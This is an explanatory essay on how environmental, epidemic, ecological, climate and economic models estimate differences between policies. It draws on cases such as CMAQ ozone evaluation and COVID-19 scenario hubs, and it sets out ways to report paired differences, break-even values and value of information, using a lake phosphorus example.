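The closest thing to a direct test comes from air-quality modelling. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses CMAQ, a model that simulates how wind, sunlight and chemical reactions move and change pollution, to judge plans for cleaner air. Modellers used to justify such models by showing that they reproduced the pollution measured in a recent year. Gilliland, Hogrefe and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic evaluation of regional air quality models*, pointed out that this checks only the level of pollution, whereas a regulator needs to know how much pollution falls when emissions fall. They proposed *dynamic evaluation*, which simulates the years before and after a known cut in emissions and compares the simulated change in pollution with the measured one.

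They chose a rule that required 21 eastern states to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases from which ozone forms, by the end of May 2004. Power stations made most of the cuts, and monitors in their chimneys recorded emissions every hour, so the size of those cuts was well known. Between the summers of 2002 and 2005, nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 40% from power stations and about 17% in total. The next table compares the fall in ozone measured at more than 700 monitoring stations with the fall simulated by CMAQ. Each range covers versions of CMAQ with different sets of chemical reactions.

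| Comparison | Measured fall in ozone (parts per billion) | Simulated fall | Share of the measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004, typical days | 10.6 | 5.1 to 6.7 | 47% to 63% |
| 2002 to 2004, worst 5% of days | 19.6 | 10.7 to 13.8 | 55% to 70% |
| 2002 to 2005, typical days | 7.0 | 3.5 to 3.8 | 50% to 54% |
| 2002 to 2005, worst 5% of days | 12.9 | 6.3 to 8.5 | 49% to 66% |

CMAQ got the direction of the change right but found only half to 70% of its size.

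The summer of 2004 was cool and wet, which would have reduced ozone even without the rule. The summers of 2002 and 2005 were both hot, so comparing them better isolates the effect of emissions. Some of the shortfall may also come from the older estimates of vehicle emissions used as inputs, which were about 20% too high. The averages leave out stations where ozone rose, which makes both the measured and simulated falls look larger.

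The simulated fall in ozone was too small partly because one error didn't cancel. With one set of reactions, CMAQ simulated too little ozone whenever the measured concentration exceeded about 90 parts per billion. Many stations exceeded this on the worst days of 2002, but few did in 2004 or 2005, so the error was large before the cut and small after it.

A later version of CMAQ was closer to the measurements on high-ozone days in both 2002 and 2005. But Foley, Hogrefe and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic evaluation of CMAQ part I*, found that it still underestimated the fall in ozone between those years, because its error was still larger in 2002. Reducing a model's error in each level improves its estimate of the difference only if the two errors also become more alike.

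In the 2008 study, the newest version of CMAQ had a smaller error for the change than for the level in parts per billion, but a larger error as a percentage. Its typical error at a station on the ten worst days was 11.7 parts per billion in 2002 and 7.5 in 2005, while its error in the average change on the worst days was 4.4. This comparison makes the change look easier to predict, because averaging over stations removes errors that differ between them. As a percentage, the error was about a tenth of the level and a third of the change.

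The EPA's rules for state plans assume that CMAQ is more reliable for changes than for levels. States divide the simulated future concentration by the simulated present concentration and multiply the result by the measured present concentration. If the model always simulates 10% too little ozone, the error cancels in the ratio. Gilliland and colleagues' results give this method modest support. On the worst days, the newest version of CMAQ simulated 66% of the measured fall in parts per billion and 73% of the measured percentage fall. On typical days it simulated 54% of both. For a station with 96 parts per billion on the worst days of 2002, the measured percentage fall would give 83 in 2005, and the ratio method would have predicted 87.

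Three states argued that because the model had underestimated past improvements, ozone would fall by more than it predicted, so they could adopt weaker plans. Foley and colleagues report that this reasoning led to wrong predictions about whether the states would meet the ozone standard in 2009. A model's error in predicting the effect of one policy may not apply to the next.

Foley and colleagues also ran CMAQ with 2005 emissions and 2002 weather, and with 2002 emissions and 2005 weather. In these runs, the cut in emissions lowered high ozone by nearly twice as much as the change in weather did. The effect of the emissions cut is a true policy difference, but no measurement exists to compare it with.

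### Extinction risk in simulated species

Conservation biologists use *population viability analysis*, which simulates births and deaths in an animal population to estimate its risk of extinction. These estimates are often very uncertain, but defenders of the method say its relative predictions, such as which policy reduces the risk most, are still useful. *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis* (McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham, 2003) examined this claim and found only two case studies that supported it.

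They tested it on 160 invented species with known growth rates, known year-to-year variation and a known *carrying capacity*, the number of animals that the habitat can support. For each species they did the following:

1. Simulate 10, 20, 50 or 100 years of population counts.
2. Estimate the species' constants from those counts alone, as a biologist would have to do.
3. Use the estimates to predict the risk of extinction within 100 years, and how much two policies would change it. One policy raises the growth rate by 5% and the other raises the carrying capacity by 50%.
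4. Repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the predictions vary.

With ten years of counts, the absolute predictions were sometimes useless. For a quarter of the species, the middle 90% of the estimated risks spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The estimated effect of a larger carrying capacity varied much less, by no more than 0.11 for any species. For the median species, the middle 90% of the estimated effects of faster growth spanned 0.05.

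These narrow ranges don't prove that the model predicts differences well, because a policy that changes the risk by 0.02 can hardly produce estimates that vary by 0.9. A more useful test is how often the model picked the better policy. McCarthy and colleagues chose the two policies so that each was better for half the species, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | 10 years of counts | 100 years of counts |
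|---|---|---|
| Better policy identified, judged by extinction risk | 67% | 92% |
| Better policy identified, judged by smallest expected population | 74% | 93% |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true extinction risk across species | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The second row uses the smallest population expected over the century, which distinguishes the policies better when extinction is unlikely. The true extinction risk was close to zero for 68% of the species, so the choice of policy hardly affected their risk.

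With ten years of counts, the model therefore did much better than guessing, but it still picked the wrong policy in a quarter to a third of cases. It was also biased towards raising the carrying capacity. Judged by the smallest population, it was right 84% of the time when that policy was better and 65% of the time when raising the growth rate was better. Short, noisy records often produced estimates of large year-to-year swings in the population. Faster growth makes such swings worse, so the model underrated raising the growth rate.

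The test included no structural error, because the same equations produced the counts and made the predictions. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that they left out imperfect surveys and uncertainty about how crowding affects growth. Their result shows that much of the parameter uncertainty cancels in the difference when the model has the right form.

Field tests are harder to interpret. *The predictive accuracy of population viability analysis* (2003) compared predictions for two small mammal species with the habitat patches they occupied. The patches that the model rated likely to be occupied generally were, and the study concluded that such models predict relative outcomes better than absolute ones. But it compared different patches, so it doesn't show that the model would predict the effect of a policy on one of them.

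Researchers had earlier tested population viability models on 21 real populations and concluded that the models predict the future well. In *The use and abuse of population viability analysis*, Coulson, Mace and colleagues attribute this result to the choice of populations. They argue that the models can be accurate only if the data are extensive and reliable, and if birth and death rates either keep varying as they did in the past or change in ways biologists can predict. Conservation policies are designed to change those rates, so a model that forecasts an undisturbed population well may forecast a managed one poorly.

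### Epidemic models that agree on the ranking

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, models gave such different case forecasts that people questioned whether they were useful. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) asked whether the disagreement mattered for the choice of policy. They reprogrammed 37 published models and started each with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the forecasts ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases. The researchers then simulated five interventions in every model, each changing its target by 30%.

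| Intervention | Models that ranked it best |
|---|---|
| Less transmission at funerals | 22 |
| Less transmission in the community | 10 |
| Lower death rate among patients | 3 |
| Less transmission in hospitals | 2 |
| More patients in hospital | 0 |

Safer funerals ranked first or second in 29 of the 37 models, and reducing community transmission did so in 33. Li and colleagues also calculated the value of information. If policymakers had known which model was right before they chose, they could have reduced expected cases by 11%. Learning only which kind of model structure was right would have allowed a 9% reduction, and learning only whether the outbreak would be large or small would have allowed 1%. Uncertainty about the outbreak's size, which worried people most, therefore had little effect on the choice.

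But the agreement is weaker than it looks. Of the eight models that explicitly represented both hospitals and funerals, six ranked community transmission first. So at least 20 of the 22 models that favoured safer funerals left out funerals, hospitals or both. To simulate safer funerals in a model without them, Li and colleagues had to decide which numbers to change, and they warn that such choices may have made the comparison less fair.

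The ranking also depends on the assumption that each intervention changes its target by 30%. If health workers could halve community transmission and the other interventions stayed at 30%, reducing community transmission would rank first in 32 models. The study left out costs. A government comparing the two would need to know what each could achieve for the money, which epidemic models can't provide.

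Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 modelling teams to compare four rules for reopening workplaces in a US county of 100,000 people (*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, 2023). The teams' 17 models disagreed widely about the number of infections but mostly ranked the rules in the same order. The table shows the medians of the combined forecasts for the six months from May 2020.

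| Rule | Days of closure | Infections | Fewer infections than with immediate reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 184 | 8,527 | 82% |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | 129 | about 16,400 | 66% |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 96 | about 26,000 | 46% |
| Reopen at once | 0 | 48,100 | |

The models agreed on the ranking, which is unsurprising because longer closures prevent more infections in almost any reasonable model. But they disagreed on the sizes of the differences, which county officials needed to weigh infections against days of closure. With these medians, staying closed is best if the county would accept a day of closure to prevent fewer than about 140 infections, and reopening at once is best if it would accept one only to prevent more than about 250. Between those thresholds, reopening when cases fall to 5% of their peak is best. A model that predicted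 half as many infections in each row would halve both thresholds.

Shea and colleagues also compared the forecasts with actual deaths. In 84 counties of similar size that had stay-at-home orders, the median number of deaths was 48, and the middle half of counties had between 27 and 71. The combined forecast for a closed county had a median of 73, with the middle half of the distribution between 12 and 228. That is reasonable for a forecast made months ahead, but the comparison tests only the level of deaths under one policy. Comparing closed counties with reopened ones would not settle the size of the difference between policies either, since counties that reopened early may have had fewer cases or more cautious residents.

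### Old climate projections, judged in two ways

Modellers published old climate projections decades before the measurements used to test them, so they could not have tuned the projections to fit them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed.

A projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because the modellers guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate these errors, the study also compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet. This ratio is closer to what someone choosing an emissions policy needs, because a policy works by changing the forcing.

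Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measured warming, and 14 were consistent with the measured warming per unit of forcing. The table gives skill scores for some of the projections. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with measurements, and a score of 0 means the projection did no better than a forecast of no warming.

| Projection | Skill for warming | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
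|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle emissions path | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, lowest emissions path | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projection had 54% more warming than occurred, but its radiative forcing also rose 27% faster than actual forcing. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

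These results are only weak evidence that the models predict responses better than levels, since the average skill is the same on both measures. More projections passed the second test partly because scientists don't know past forcing exactly, so a wider range of projections counts as consistent. For Manabe's projection, the uncertainty range of the skill score is 0.57 to 0.99 for warming and −0.11 to 0.94 for warming per unit of forcing.

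Some of the earliest climate models were better at predicting the level of warming than the difference between two policies, because two errors offset each other in the level. The models ignored the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made them too sensitive to forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. Their warming came out about right, but they would have exaggerated how much a cut in carbon dioxide reduces warming over the next few decades. Leaving out the other gases adds the same error to the forecast for each policy, so it cancels in the difference, but the excessive sensitivity multiplies the difference.

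Hansen's lowest path is the closest the study comes to testing strict climate policy. Its forcing stops rising after 2000, but the oceans keep catching up with earlier forcing, so warming per unit of forcing comes out too high. The path's low score reflects the limits of this measure, which works only when forcing rises steadily. The world did not follow that path, so observations can't show whether the model was right about it.

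### Structural errors that a policy reveals

A model can reproduce the past almost perfectly and still be wrong about what a policy will do. Lin and Beck (2011) give an example in *A Numerical Study of Accounting for Structural Error and Uncertainty*. They simulated a tank in which bacteria feed on a pollutant, as in a sewage works, treated this simulation as the truth, and fitted a simpler model to its output. In the simpler model, the bacteria always remove the pollutant at the same proportional rate, whereas in the simulated tank the rate also depends on how many bacteria there are and how much they can eat.

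The fitted model reproduced the number of bacteria and the lower pollutant concentrations well but failed at high concentrations. If the incoming water has a pollutant concentration of 20 units, the equations give a long-run outgoing concentration of 1.5 units for the true system and 1.45 for the simpler model, so the simpler model forecasts the level well.

If a policy halves the incoming concentration to 10 units, the simpler model predicts that the outgoing concentration also halves, to 0.72. In the true system, the policy has no effect on the outgoing concentration, which stays at 1.5 because less food supports fewer bacteria, and the smaller population leaves just as much pollutant behind.

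A standard uncertainty analysis would not reveal this. The fitted removal rate has a standard error of about 9%, so paired runs of the simpler model would give a reduction of 0.72 ± 0.06, more than ten standard errors from the true value of zero. The structural error can't cancel in the difference because it is tiny under the old policy and as large as the whole predicted effect under the new one.

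Running several models helps only if they are wrong in different ways. Lin and Beck note that alternative models of the climate tend to have similar structural errors, which can make the consensus among them seem stronger than it is. Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. The average of n equally good models is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + 0.5 × (n − 1))

independent ones. For Shea and colleagues' 17 models, that would be 1.9 independent models, and for Li and colleagues' 37 it would be 1.95. Doubling the number of models would add almost nothing. An error that many models have in common doesn't necessarily cancel between policies, so every model can agree about a difference and be wrong.

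### People who respond to the policy

In economics, the standard example of a structural error is failing to account for a change in people's behaviour. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the constants in economic models partly reflect how people expected governments to act. If a government changes its policy, people's expectations change, and so do the constants.

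Suppose in past data, unemployment was half a point lower whenever inflation was one point higher than usual. A model fitted to the data predicts that four points of extra inflation every year will cut unemployment by two points. But perhaps inflation reduced unemployment only because it surprised people. Firms saw their prices rise, thought demand for their own goods had increased, and hired more workers. If so, the effect would disappear once inflation was always four points higher, because everyone would expect it.

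Lucas's critique applies to paired runs because the modeller keeps the parameters the same under both policies. If people respond to the new policy in a way that changes a parameter, the estimated difference leaves out that response. Lucas concluded that a model's success in short-term forecasting is not evidence of how well it can evaluate policies.

The critique matters less for small policies, or for policies that resemble past ones, since people have little reason to change their expectations. Economists responded to the critique by building models of how people decide, with constants that describe tastes and technology. These constants should be more stable, but a policy may change them too, and the model may be wrong.

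Epidemic models have a similar problem. When hospitals fill up, many people stay home without an order. A model that ignores this will forecast too many infections in a county that reopens and overestimate the effect of closure.

### Choosing a model by its forecasts

David Hendry and Grayham Mizon argued against choosing models for economic policy by how well they forecast in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (2000). When the economy shifts unexpectedly, simple statistical methods often forecast better than models of how the economy works, but they may provide no information about the effects of policy.

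The lake example shows why. The model estimates that 70 tonnes of phosphorus reach the lake each year and that upgrading the treatment plant would remove 10. Suppose a new town upstream permanently adds 15 tonnes a year. The model, fitted to older data, keeps forecasting 70 tonnes while the true load is 85. A rule that forecasts last year's load will be right from the second year on. The rule forecasts the load much more accurately than the model, but it doesn't include the treatment plant, so it predicts that the upgrade will have no effect. The model still predicts the effect of the upgrade correctly, despite its 15-tonne error in the level.

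Hendry and Mizon's solution was to add the change that the policy model predicts to the level from the statistical forecast. For the lake, this gives 85 − 10 = 75 tonnes after the upgrade. The EPA's method for ozone is similar, but it multiplies a measured level by a simulated ratio. Both methods assume that whatever made the model wrong about the level didn't also change the effect of the policy. If the new town sent its sewage to the same plant, the upgrade would remove more than 10 tonnes.

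We therefore can't accept or reject a model for policy use based only on whether its forecast succeeded. When a forecast fails, we need to know why. An error caused by a new town upstream doesn't undermine the estimate of the upgrade's effect, but an error caused by an unexpected change in how well the plant works does.

### Confidence inside the model

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which the model is perfect. They argue that decisions are more robust when based on estimates of real quantities, with the uncertainty stated openly, than when based on what is optimal in model-land.

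Estimates of policy differences are particularly prone to this problem because matched random draws can make them look precise. The reduction of 0.72 ± 0.06 in the tank of bacteria is correct for the model, but not necessarily for a real tank.

Thompson and Smith suggest two ways to judge how far to trust a model. One is to test it repeatedly on data it hasn't seen, which works for tasks like weather forecasting, where new data arrive every day. The other is to ask experts how far they trust the model for the question at hand. Dynamic evaluation takes the first approach, and other policies that many places adopt at different times could allow similar tests. For a policy that has never been tried, only expert judgement is available.

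Such a judgement can be simple. In the lake example, the upgrade removes 10 ± 1.8 tonnes, and it has to remove 8 to justify its cost. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that towns upstream will respond by cleaning their own sewage less, which would halve the reduction. The expected reduction falls from 10 tonnes to 9.5, and the chance that the upgrade isn't worth its cost rises from 13% to about 22%. The authority should still upgrade, but it has a good reason to find out what the towns plan to do.

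## Identifying and reporting the quantity a decision depends on

A modeller who knows how a choice will be made can work out which numbers to report before running the model. The lake upgrade can serve as the example, now in money. Suppose the water authority would pay €100,000 a year to keep one tonne of phosphorus out of the lake, and the upgrade costs €800,000 ± 100,000 a year. (The cost was certain in the earlier calculations.)

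### A procedure for two options

1. Name the options and the objective. Here the options are the old plant and the upgrade, and the objective is the value of the phosphorus kept out of the lake minus the cost.
2. Write the net benefit of one option minus the net benefit of the other. With v for the value of a tonne, f for the fraction removed, P for the plant's load and C for the cost, this is D = v × f × P − C.
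3. Sort the unknowns. The river's load cancels, so it doesn't appear in the formula. P and v are scale factors. The errors in f and C remain in full, because they affect only the upgrade.
4. Run the model under both options with the same parameters and the same random events, and subtract within each pair.
5. For each unknown that is left, find the value at which D changes sign, and calculate what the authority would gain by learning the truth.

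Few models reduce to one line of algebra. For the rest, the modeller can do step 3 by changing one input in both runs and checking whether D changes. If D stays the same, the error in that input cancels.

Identifying the quantity a decision depends on can be the slowest step. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, reviewed the first 17 rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, where designing a round took a median of 32.5 days. They sort the factors that differ between scenarios into decisions and uncertainties, and the same factor can be either, depending on who is choosing. A federal recommendation to vaccinate is a decision for the agency that issues it, but an uncertainty that affects every staffing plan a hospital might choose.

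Only nine of the 17 rounds varied a decision. Three of these compared only decisions, and six crossed a decision with an uncertainty, such as how well a new variant escapes immunity. Crossing the two tests whether the uncertainty could reverse the choice, and it never did in these six rounds. That may mean the choices were safe, but Runge and colleagues also ask whether the designers had picked the uncertainties that mattered most to the decision.

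### A sample report

The authority could get its results in two short tables. The first gives averages, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Old plant | Upgrade | Upgrade minus old plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus reaching the lake, tonnes a year | 70 (45 to 95) | 60 (35 to 85) | −10 (−13 to −7) |
| Chance of staying below the 65-tonne limit | 37% | 63% | +26 points |
| Net benefit a year | | | €200,000 (−€140,000 to €540,000) |
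| Chance of being the better option | 17% | 83% | |
| The same, with a 10% chance that towns upstream clean less | 25% | 75% | |

The 83% assumes that the model is right, so the second table covers the unknowns. All but its last row assume that the towns don't respond, and the last row allows for the chance that their response halves the reduction.

| Unknown | Estimate | Break-even value | Gain from learning the truth, per year |
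|---|---|---|---|
| River's load | 50 ± 15 tonnes | none | €0 |
| Plant's load | 20 ± 3 tonnes | 16 tonnes | €6,000 |
| Fraction removed | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | €800 |
| Cost | €800,000 ± 100,000 | €1,000,000 | €800 |
| Value of a tonne kept out | €100,000 | €80,000 | |
| Chance that towns clean less | 10% | 40% | €30,000 |

A *break-even value* is the value of an unknown at which the two options are equally good, with everything else at its best estimate. For the plant's load it is 16 tonnes, and below that the authority should keep the old plant. The best estimate of the load is 1.3 standard deviations above its break-even value. The estimates of the cost and the fraction removed are further from theirs, so of the three, the authority should measure the load first.

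Finding out the towns' plans is worth five times as much. If they will respond, upgrading loses €300,000 a year on average, so knowing their plans would save the authority that sum in one case out of ten. The last column gives the most that a perfect study could be worth per year of the upgrade's operation, calculated as the expected value of perfect information for one unknown at a time. The value of a tonne has no entry because it is a judgement about what matters, which a study of the lake can't settle.

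Break-even analysis changes one unknown at a time, so it can miss cases where two unknowns together reverse a choice that neither would reverse alone. If the plant's load is 17 tonnes and the upgrade removes 45% of it, each is only one standard deviation below its estimate. The reduction is then 7.65 tonnes, worth €765,000, which is less than the upgrade costs. NICE, in its manual on evaluating treatments, calls the break-even value a switching value and asks analysts to state how far it lies from the best estimate. NICE warns against the method for unknowns that are highly correlated with other influential ones. It also warns that one-at-a-time analyses become less helpful as the number of unknowns grows, and recommends varying all of them together.

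### How health economists report a difference

If the authority cannot agree on what a tonne is worth, the modeller can calculate the chance that the upgrade is better for several values of v. The chance is 9% at €60,000 a tonne, 50% at €80,000, 83% at €100,000 and 95% at €120,000. Health economists plot the same kind of result as a *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, with the price the health service will pay for a unit of health on the horizontal axis and the probability that a treatment is worth its cost on the vertical axis. A reader who disagrees with the modeller about the price can find the probability at their own.

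In its manual, last reviewed in March 2026, NICE asks for this curve and for the probability that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY (a year of life in full health). Where appropriate, it also asks for the expected *net health benefit*, which is the extra health minus the health that the extra money would buy elsewhere. Suppose a new drug gives 0.5 more QALYs than the old one and costs £10,000 more. At £25,000 per QALY, the money would buy 0.4 QALYs elsewhere, so the net health benefit is 0.1 QALYs. At £35,000, it is about 0.21.

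The probability that one option is better can mislead if it is reported without the average difference. Suppose a new treatment's net benefit is 1 unit higher than the old one's in 60% of futures and 3 units lower in the other 40%. The new treatment is probably better, but it is 0.6 units worse on average, so a service that maximises expected net benefit should refuse it. NICE therefore also asks for the *acceptability frontier*, which gives the probability of being cost-effective only for the option with the highest expected net benefit. With several options, that probability can be well below a half. For example, if three treatments are about equally good, the one with the highest average may have only a 40% chance of being the best.

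NICE also defines *decision uncertainty* as the probability that knowing the true cost-effectiveness would change the decision. For the lake this is 17%, or 25% with the towns included. This probability doesn't measure how much a wrong choice would lose, so it should appear next to the value of information.

### Goals and thresholds

Many environmental managers have a target to meet. In *Better ignorant than misled*, a conference talk on ecological forecasts, Hobbs (2013) proposed reporting the probability of meeting each target under an action next to the probability of meeting it if managers do nothing. The second row of the first sample table does this for the legal limit.

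Hobbs counts it as an advantage that greater uncertainty favours prudence, because the two policies' probabilities of meeting a target converge. If the river's load were uncertain by 30 tonnes instead of 15, the chance of staying below the limit would be 43% with the old plant and 57% with the upgrade, a gain of 14 points instead of 26. The smaller gain is correct if the harm comes from exceeding 65 tonnes. But if the limit is only a convenient way of saying "less phosphorus", the upgrade seems about half as useful although it removes the same 10 tonnes. The probabilities also don't always converge. In the flood example, greater uncertainty could raise the estimated probability that the reservoir prevents a flood.

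### A river in Norway

Starrfelt and Kaste, in *Bayesian uncertainty assessment of a semi-distributed integrated catchment model of phosphorus transport*, reported levels and paired differences in one table for the river Hobøl, which feeds Lake Vansjø in Norway. They fitted a model to two years of measurements and kept about 4,000 parameter sets that were consistent with the data. They ran each set for 1995 to 2005 under current land use and two scenarios. In the best case, sewage and other effluent fell by 90%, farmers halved their fertiliser, and a quarter of the land under crops and vegetables became grass. In the worst case, farming expanded and used more fertiliser. Starrfelt and Kaste then divided each year's load under a scenario by the load under current land use for the same year and parameter set.

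| | Yearly load, tonnes: median (95% interval) | Ratio to current land use: median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Current land use | 12.0 (5.2 to 108) | 1 |
| Worst case | 16.7 (7.2 to 132) | 1.30 (1.02 to 2.39) |
| Best case | 11.1 (4.1 to 103) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.39) |

The loads overlap almost entirely, partly because they mix dry years with a year of severe flooding. The ratios show that the worst case almost certainly raises the load and that the best case has a 78% probability of lowering it. Treating the published loads as independent would reduce that probability to about 53%.

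The remaining 22% arises because Starrfelt and Kaste had measurements only from the river, so they couldn't tell how much phosphorus came from cropland and how much from grass. Parameters that attribute most of it to grass fit the past measurements as well as parameters that attribute most of it to cropland, but they imply that turning cropland into grass adds phosphorus. This unknown hardly affects the forecast for current land use, so a modeller who studied only that forecast would miss it. Measuring runoff from a few fields of each kind would probably inform this decision more than many more years of river data. The 0.78 also depends on the assumption that the water-flow model feeding the phosphorus model is correct.

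The best-fitting set of parameters gave a 19% cut in phosphorus, compared with a median cut of 11% over all the sets. Comparing the published loads gives a cut of 7% using medians and 5% using means. All four figures are calculated correctly, but the 5% is the most relevant to someone who cares about the total tonnage reaching the lake, because it gives full weight to the flood years that carry most of the phosphorus.

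### Sorting the runs by whether the policy fails

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways to use the same simulations. In "predict then act", analysts first settle the probabilities, then report the distribution of an outcome or the expected utility of each policy. The alternative is to assess the risks of a particular policy by sorting the runs into those where it does well and those where it does badly, then looking for what the bad runs have in common. Decision makers can then look for a cheap way to protect themselves.

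For the lake, the upgrade does badly in 17% of the paired runs. In those runs the plant's load averages 16.7 tonnes instead of 20, the upgrade removes 46% of it instead of 50%, and the cost averages about €870,000. The river's load is no different from usual. The authority could protect itself by metering the plant's discharge before it signs and by agreeing a fixed price with the builder.

Lempert and colleagues recommend this approach when people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values, which they think is true of climate policy. The analysis then ends with the probability someone would need to believe in order to abandon the policy, such as the 40% in the second sample table. Officials who put the chance that the towns respond at 5% and officials who put it at 30% can both support the upgrade, because both estimates are below 40%.

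Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach still depends on judgement. Analysts choose which models, ranges and policies to include, and a danger nobody thought of will not appear among the bad runs. Lempert and colleagues also accept that the predict-then-act approach needs less computing and is probably more useful when science can set firm limits on the problem. Both approaches can start from the same paired runs, so a modeller can report the results both ways.

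### Common mistakes

The choice between two policies can matter even when the intervals for their outcomes overlap. Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, combined projections from nine teams at the hub. If immunity faded quickly, they projected 931,000 hospitalisations with no vaccine recommendation (95% interval 0.5 to 1.3 million) and 814,000 with a recommendation for everyone (0.4 to 1.2 million). These intervals overlap, but Loo and colleagues estimate that the recommendation prevents 104,000 hospitalisations, with an interval of 55,000 to 153,000.

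The wide intervals are projection intervals, which cover the possible numbers of hospitalisations, while the narrow one is a confidence interval from a meta-analysis, which covers the average effect across models. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from averaging, and the effect in any one future is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. A report that shows both kinds side by side should label each by type.

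The projections also show how an error in the level can affect the difference. Loo and colleagues expected the main wave in winter, but it peaked in August 2024. A vaccine that arrives on 1 September can't prevent hospitalisations in August, so the projected benefit was probably too large. Loo and colleagues describe the benefit as robust because it was similar whether immunity faded slowly or quickly, but both sets of scenarios put the peak in winter.

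Subtracting the quantiles of separate forecasts is another mistake. Subtracting the low quantile from the low and the high from the high matches outcomes by rank, which Lu and Srivastava justify only under a strong assumption. For the lake, this gives a 90% interval of 9.7 to 10.3 tonnes for the reduction, instead of 7 to 13. Subtracting central figures can also give the wrong answer. The difference between Loo and colleagues' two projections is 117,000 hospitalisations prevented, 13,000 more than their own estimate of the effect.

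Comparing runs from different versions of a model mixes the effect of the policy with the effect of changes to the model. Runge and colleagues advise modellers to record everything that changes between rounds, including the data, the policies under consideration and the models. Collections of published scenarios carry a similar risk. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute, reports that Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters found that models with many scenarios in the IPCC's database had a substantial influence on the IPCC's summary of ways to cut emissions. Different models reach the same climate target in different ways. If one model supplied most of the scenarios for a strict target and another most of those for a loose one, the difference between the two groups would partly reflect differences between the models. Calculating the difference within each model before averaging across models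 avoids this.

Some reports give a range for the baseline but a single number for the policy's effect, so readers have only the baseline's range to judge the effect by. For the lake, they would compare a reduction of 10 tonnes with an uncertainty of 15 and think the effect too small to distinguish from the uncertainty. For the Norwegian river, they might trust the 19% cut from the best-fitting run because that run matched the measurements.

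### What official guidance asks for

Health economics has the most detailed rules. NICE asks for results as differences between treatments, with the probability of error and the unknowns that matter most. It also asks analysts to account for correlations between unknowns, but to assume perfect correlation only when they have evidence for it.

Under the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, authors state their confidence in a finding based on the evidence and expert agreement. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%. They can apply these terms to a difference between two policies as easily as to an absolute outcome, but the guidance doesn't require them to pair scenarios. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the IPCC had not updated this framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently. Miersch,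 Lamb and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, have since worked to adapt it to studies of what climate policies achieve.

The IPCC has also argued over whether to give emissions scenarios probabilities. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts how the scientists who built its scenarios in 2000 refused to do so, despite pressure to name a most likely one. Leaving out probabilities suits a government that is choosing its own emissions policy. But a coastal town deciding how high to build a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so it has to give the scenarios some probabilities or find a wall height that does reasonably well in all of them.

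Epidemic modellers have moved furthest towards reporting differences. Runge and colleagues recommend pairing runs across scenarios wherever possible, with the same starting conditions and parameters, and say that even partial pairing helps. They also point out that publishing individual runs, rather than only summaries, lets others compare scenarios later. The public summary from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gives an estimate, with an interval, of how many more hospitalisations a universal vaccine recommendation prevents than one for high-risk groups. The EU's health agency, ECDC, projected that in 2024/25 influenza vaccination would prevent 26% to 41% of influenza hospitalisations among people aged 65 and over. That range comes from varying the assumptions about vaccine coverage and how easily the virus spreads, so it doesn't show how likely each value is.

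Integrated assessment modellers also share a set of criteria for judging scenarios, published by their consortium, the IAMC. The criteria check scenarios against observations, near-term projections and sustainability targets. They mostly test levels, so they don't check a model's estimate of a policy's effect.

Runge and colleagues list as open questions whether readers understand these results best as words, numbers or graphs, and whether the answer is the same for people who are less comfortable with numbers. Words alone are risky, because the science advisers in Morgan's survey disagreed widely about what "likely" means. A modeller can at least test a draft on a few of the people who will use it, by asking which option they would choose and what would change their minds. If they say the forecasts overlap too much to tell, the report should show the paired difference more prominently.
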